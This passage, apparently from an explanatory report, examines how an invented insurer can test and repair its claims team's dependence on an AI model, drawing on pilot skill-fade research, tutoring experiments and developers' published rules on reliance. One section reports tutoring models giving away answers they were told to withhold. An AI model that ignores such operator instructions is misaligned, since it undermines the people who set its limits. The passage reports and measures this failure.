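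Dropping a task can also be sensible. InfoQ advises discarding queued requests when the sender has stopped waiting for an answer. The claims team could skip the letter that promises a decision soon if the decision is ready to send. But a manager should choose what to drop and record it, and nobody can discard a claim just because it's old.

### Work that only the model has ever done

Since adopting the model, the insurer might have begun checking the photographs in every claim against those in past claims, to catch people who claim twice for the same damage. Handlers never did this for 600 claims a day, so there is no earlier figure to compare with, and nobody has lost a skill.

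The insurer used to manage without the comparison, but it may not be able to now if other things have changed. If it closed its fraud team because the model was checking every photograph, an outage would leave it with neither the model nor the investigators. The verdict should therefore depend on today's limits and on who relies on the work now. If the insurer can go a month without the comparison and stay within its limit on fraudulent payments, it has lost a convenience; otherwise it has lost a function, even though that function is only a year old.

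### People who can produce but no longer check

Some handlers may still decide claims competently by hand but struggle to find mistakes in someone else's decisions. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code. A test based only on handlers' own decisions would miss this weakness.

It matters most when the replacement is another model. Suppose the second supplier's model is wrong on 6% of claims. Handlers who catch half of its mistakes would bring the rate down to 3%, within the limit, while handlers who catch only a quarter would leave it at 4.5%. Both teams would close claims at the same speed, and both might have done equally well in a test where they worked by hand. The insurer can tell them apart by having them review finished decisions with planted errors.

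## Repairing a workflow that fails the test

For each function that failed the test, the insurer can accept its dependence on the model, hedge it or reverse it, so a failure doesn't have to mean going back to working by hand. Accepting the dependence means deciding, in writing, that the office can live with the loss. Hedging means keeping the model but adding something that limits the harm when the model is unavailable, such as a simpler tool. Reversing the dependence means restoring people's ability to do the work without the model, or permanently giving some of the work back to them.

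The choice can differ between functions. The invented insurer could accept that refusal letters are plainer without the model, and hedge against slow decisions. For house fire claims, where one mistake costs $5,000, it could reverse the dependence by having handlers decide every claim before seeing the model's proposal.

Without the model, the team makes 360 decisions a day and gets 18 wrong, when it would get about 7 of them wrong with the model. At $500 each, the extra mistakes cost about $5,400 for each day of outage, or $27,000 a year if the model is out for five days. Rehiring ten handlers at, say, $60,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, which is too much to spend on covering five scattered days. A single five-week outage might justify the expense, because customers would start to wait longer than the ten-day limit.

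The insurer would still be breaking its 4% limit on those five days, so accepting the dependence means changing the limit. The insurer can reasonably argue for this, because it based the limit on its complaints staff, who can correct 24 wrong decisions a day, and a day without the model produces only 18. But a manager who has just failed a test will easily find such arguments, so someone outside the claims team should approve a separate limit for outages before the next test.

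### When a skill isn't worth keeping

People already rely on doctors and encyclopedias without being able to verify what they learn from them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say they think many forms of dependence on AI can be just as healthy, provided the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. For individual users, they add a test of whether the person "would endorse" the reliance "on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it.

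Anthropic sells the model that people would depend on, so the conditions for relying on it deserve a close look. A patient without medical training can trust a doctor because other doctors examine and license that doctor, and sometimes bar doctors from practice. An office where nobody can decide a claim by hand has lost the people who could check the model in this way. Nobody there would know if the model got worse, so the office can't adjust its trust to match the model's reliability.

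Models also differ from calculators in that they can change overnight. A broken calculator is easy to replace, but an outage takes the model away from all 20 desks at once. The part of a skill that people need for checking answers is worth keeping even when the rest isn't. People who have forgotten long division can usually still tell that a calculator's answer is ten times too big. Handlers may be able to do without valuing a roof to the nearest dollar, but if they no longer know that $400 is far too little, they can't check the model.

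It also matters who endorses the arrangement. On reflection, the insurer may be content with it, while a handler who can no longer get a job at an office without the model is not.

The comparison with doctors suggests an arrangement that would take less staff time than keeping everyone in practice. If six of the 20 handlers worked by hand one day a week, fewer than two handlers a day would be away from the model, which the team can manage. In an outage, those six could close 108 claims a day, probably enough for the house fires and burst pipes that can't wait. The other 14 wouldn't need to stay in practice. This could work because claims can move from one handler to another, but it would be a poor plan for an airline, where either pilot may have to take over.

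### Matching the remedy to the cause

Offices tend to respond to a bad result with a training course, whatever the cause.

| What the team lacks | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that has faded | Regular work by hand, with feedback | Too few people to keep up with the queue |
| A skill that people never learned | Training on old claims with known answers, before they get the model | Slow to take effect |
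| Enough people | More handlers, or trained staff from other teams on call | The error rate |
| Old tools and procedures | A simple rule-based tool and an up-to-date manual | Claims that the rules don't cover |
| Access to the model | A second supplier | Days when both suppliers fail |
| A way past one blocked step | Two named people who can release payments by hand | Everything else |

A handler with twenty years' experience may need only a few days of unaided claims to recover their skills, but someone who joined last spring has no such skills to recover. They need training, and an occasional day without the model will teach them little. The insurer could have new handlers work without the model for their first three months. If four of the 20 handlers leave each year, their replacements would work unaided for a combined twelve months, so on average one new handler would be working without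 the model at any time. This would use at least 14 claims a day of the team's spare capacity of 40. Having two experienced handlers on rotation as well would bring the total to 42, slightly more than the team can spare, so the rotation would have to shrink to one.

A second supplier restores speed more cheaply than any of this, but only if the handlers catch enough of an unfamiliar model's mistakes. Sending 30 ordinary claims a day through the second supplier's model would show whether they do, and whether the contract, passwords and instructions still work. But a second supplier doesn't improve the handlers' ability to work without a model, and may weaken it by giving managers a reason to cancel the practice days.

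### A simple tool instead of the model

The insurer could also give the handlers a small backup program that runs on its own computers and applies written rules. The program would confirm that the policy was in force, look up standard repair prices and subtract the customer's share of the loss. It couldn't read photographs or letters, but with it each handler would close 24 claims a day without the model instead of 18.

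By the same backlog arithmetic as before, the team closes 480 claims a day and falls short by 120. After *t* days, a new claim faces a wait of

120*t* ÷ 480 = *t* ÷ 4 days,

which reaches ten days when *t* = 40.

| Invented team, without the model | By hand | With the rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims closed per day | 360 | 480 |
| Growth of the backlog per day | 240 | 120 |
| Day from which a new claim faces a ten-day wait | 15 | 40 |
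| Day on which the first customer has waited too long | 25 | 50 |
| Working days needed to recover from a five-day outage | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions per day, if 5% are wrong | 18 | 24 |

Output rises by a third, but the insurer reaches the ten-day limit on day 40 instead of day 15, because the tool halves the daily shortfall and speeds up work on claims already waiting. To stop the queue from growing, the insurer would need five more handlers with the tool, or 14 without it.

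The last row shows a drawback. The tool makes the team faster without making it more careful, so a team that gets 5% of claims wrong makes more mistakes each day, and the complaints staff can correct only 24. The handlers could use some of the time they save to check their work. A claim takes nearly 27 minutes by hand and 20 with the tool. If they spent half of the difference on a second look, they would close about 411 claims a day, and the ten-day limit would fall on about day 22. The insurer would have to measure whether the second look brings errors below 4%.

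Rules go out of date, as manuals do. If handlers use the tool only in emergencies, nobody will notice that its repair prices are three years old. Handlers on rotation should therefore use it, which also lets them practise with what they would have in an outage.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have faced this problem for longer than office workers, and researchers have tested which skills they lose. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), a team led by Steve Casner of NASA asked experienced pilots to fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had held up well. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that this was true even of pilots who said they seldom practised.

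Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with thinking tasks: keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Older research that Casner's team cites found the same split, with thinking skills significantly worse after four months without flying.

Claims work relies almost entirely on the second kind of skill. A handler who returns to the old screens after a year will probably remember how to enter a payment, which could make everyone think they can still work the old way. The handler is more likely to have become worse at deciding what to check next or noticing that an invoice doesn't match the photograph. Practice sessions should therefore include difficult claims as well as windscreen claims. The four months are only a rough guide to how soon these skills fade, because handlers who still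 read files every day get more practice than pilots who had stopped flying altogether.

How people behave while the automation is running may matter as well. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, pilots' results on the thinking tasks were related to how often their minds wandered from the flight when the automation was on. Attentive supervision may itself be a form of practice, or weaker pilots may drift off more, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right. If attention does preserve skill, a handler who reads each file before approving it loses less skill than one who doesn't, and a target that leaves time for reading is more useful than an occasional practice day.

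Regulators now encourage practice during ordinary flights. In the United States, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines guidance on flying by hand, managing automation and monitoring the aircraft. A passage that bLizZuE copied to a pilots' forum in *AC 120-123* encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and to practise with different parts of the automation switched off. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on normal routes.

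Both documents offer recommendations, and neither passage specifies a number of hours of practice. Switching off different parts would also work well in an office. The insurer could hide the proposed amounts but keep the summaries one day, and do the reverse another day. The testing rotation already has each handler work by hand for a full day every two weeks, so it can also serve as practice if someone tells the handlers which decisions were wrong.

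### Turkish students with and without hints

The model can be part of a repair if its help leaves people able to work alone. The best-known test of this is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of high-school students practising mathematics. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 839 students in Turkey took part, and the researchers randomly assigned whole groups of students rather than individuals. Some practised with plain GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Others used a tutor version, with instructions based on teachers' advice and a rule against giving direct answers. The rest had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without help.

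| Group | Practice score | Exam score | Exam gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Baseline | Baseline | 0 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower | −0.19 |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same | −0.01 |

A gap of 0.19 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the researchers attribute the gap to students relying on plain GPT-4 to solve the problems and never understanding the mathematics well enough for the exam.

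Students who used the tutor version more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone. Live in the Future, a website that reports the practice scores, nevertheless lists the tutor's effect on learning as positive. The tutor prevented the harm but taught students nothing extra, a distinction that *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) also draws. In the claims office, a model that gives hints might therefore slow the decline in unaided work, but this result gives no reason to expect it to replace practice.

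The hints may not be what helped, because the tutor version, unlike plain GPT-4, both withheld answers and had the teachers' input, and the experiment didn't test these separately. Liu and colleagues saw a smaller difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, which also suggests that hints help, but those people chose for themselves which to ask for. The students were also learning something new, so the result applies better to last spring's recruits than to handlers who have decided claims for twenty years.

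A well-designed tutor can produce a net gain in learning. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring* describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in undergraduate physics, in which students learned more in the short term from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a class with active exercises. The Turkish experiment used a different comparison group, though, students who practised alone. Neither experiment can help an insurer much in predicting how well its own handlers will work by hand a few months later.

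### Making people decide first

Designers can also change the interface rather than the model. A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes three versions. One has people make their own decision before they see the AI's, another delays the AI's suggestion, and a third shows it only to people who ask.

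*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared such features with the more usual remedy of explaining the AI's suggestion. People relied on the AI's wrong suggestions less when the screen made them think than when it gave them an explanation to read. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others, but they are presumably the handlers who needed the least help.

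A manager who chooses an interface by asking handlers which one they like would therefore tend to choose the one that protects them least. Ignoring their preferences also carries risks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse or lose trust in the system. Handlers who dislike entering their own estimate can also avoid making one by typing "$1" 30 times a day.

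The extra time limits this insurer more than the handlers' opinions do. Each handler has 30 claims a day and half an hour to spare, so a feature that adds one minute to every claim uses all of that time, and a slower one makes the queue grow. A rough first estimate might fit into a minute, but a full decision takes nearly 27 minutes. A delay could add less time than it seems to if the handler reads the file while waiting. The insurer could also ask for a first decision only on claims above a certain amount. If that were one claim in five, the handler could spend five extra minutes on each of those claims.

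These experiments measured only how people decide while the AI is available, so they don't show whether handlers who form their own view first do better once the model is removed. Some benefit is plausible, because these handlers practise forming a view themselves.

### What developers want their models to do

Companies that make AI models now publish rules about reliance. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid encouraging people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. It should consider whether a user has said they want to improve their own abilities, and whether it can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them. Claude should also respect reasonable product decisions by the business that deploys it, without asking for a justification.

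OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists "human agency" as one of the five, described as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), put more weight on people's freedom to use and customise the tool as they liked. OpenAI also limits what a model may do in the name of agency. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says a model may help a user reflect on a choice but should not replace the user's judgement with its own guess about what they "really" want. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the new version is much like the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard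 cases.

A claims office is one of those hard cases. Both companies' rules are easiest to apply to a person in a conversation who can say, "I'd like to learn this." The insurer's software sends the model a file and requests an amount. Because no handler takes part in that exchange, the model has no sign that anyone wants to learn and no information that the office has let ten people go. An insurer that wants the model to protect its handlers' skills will have to include that in its own instructions. For example, it could instruct the model to list what to check on difficult claims and withhold the amount until the handler has entered one.

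Some chatbots offer this behaviour as a *learning mode*, a setting in which the model asks questions and gives hints rather than finished answers. It resembles the tutor version in the Turkish experiment, but users can usually switch it off, and many would. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college STEM students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. A handler with 30 claims to close has a stronger reason than a student to want the answer.

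It is much less clear whether models follow these rules than what the rules are. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on Reuters.

Independent evidence comes mostly from tutoring, and from weaker models than people use now. *EduGuard* (2026) tested two models instructed to act as programming tutors, a small OpenAI model and a version of Meta's Llama. They scored 22.7% and 25.4% on "leakage", a measure of how often a tutor gives away what it should have held back. The results were more encouraging in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms. Human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and approved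 the vast majority of its draft messages without edits. Approval is weak evidence by itself, as the coding agents' users showed, and the trial didn't measure long-term learning. *Examining Variation* adds that nobody seems to have studied whether a tutor with such rules changes its approach when a student stays stuck, which is when the pressure to give the answer is greatest.

Without waiting for better studies, an insurer can give the model 100 old claims, tell it to hold back the amount, and count how often the amount appears anyway. The test takes an afternoon and is worth repeating whenever the vendor changes the model.

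### When to test again

Repairs need testing as much as the original workflow did, and some are much easier to test than others. If the rule-based tool raises output from 18 to 24 claims a day, the insurer will see the increase within a week. Checking whether practice has cut wrong decisions from 5% to 3% takes longer. To show that a true rate of 3% is below the 4% limit, the insurer needs about 2,800 unaided decisions, which take 78 working days at 36 a day.

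The tool shortens this because a handler who closes 24 claims a day without the model reduces the team's output by only 8 claims a day instead of 14. Four handlers could therefore be on rotation at once, and the team would still have a margin of eight claims. They would produce 96 decisions a day and reach 2,800 in about 30 working days. Grading would then become the bottleneck, because checking 96 claims a day takes four people even with the tool.

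Good results straight after a training course don't show that people will retain what they learned, so the insurer should test them again a few months later. The pilots' four months are the nearest thing to evidence about how long to wait, but they come from a different job, so testing every quarter is only a sensible starting guess. If two or three quarters pass with no decline, the insurer can test less often.

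Some events should bring the next test forward, whatever the calendar says:

- The vendor replaces the model, or the insurer gives it a new task.
- Several experienced handlers leave within a few months.
- The insurer starts selling a new kind of policy, which nobody has ever handled without the model.
- Someone cancels a licence, retires an old tool or changes the payment system.
- Handlers stop catching planted errors that they used to catch.

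The insurer should also reconsider the dependences on the model that it has accepted. It may have accepted that refusal letters would be slower without the model when the model drafted 20 a day, and never reviewed that decision after the number rose to 200.
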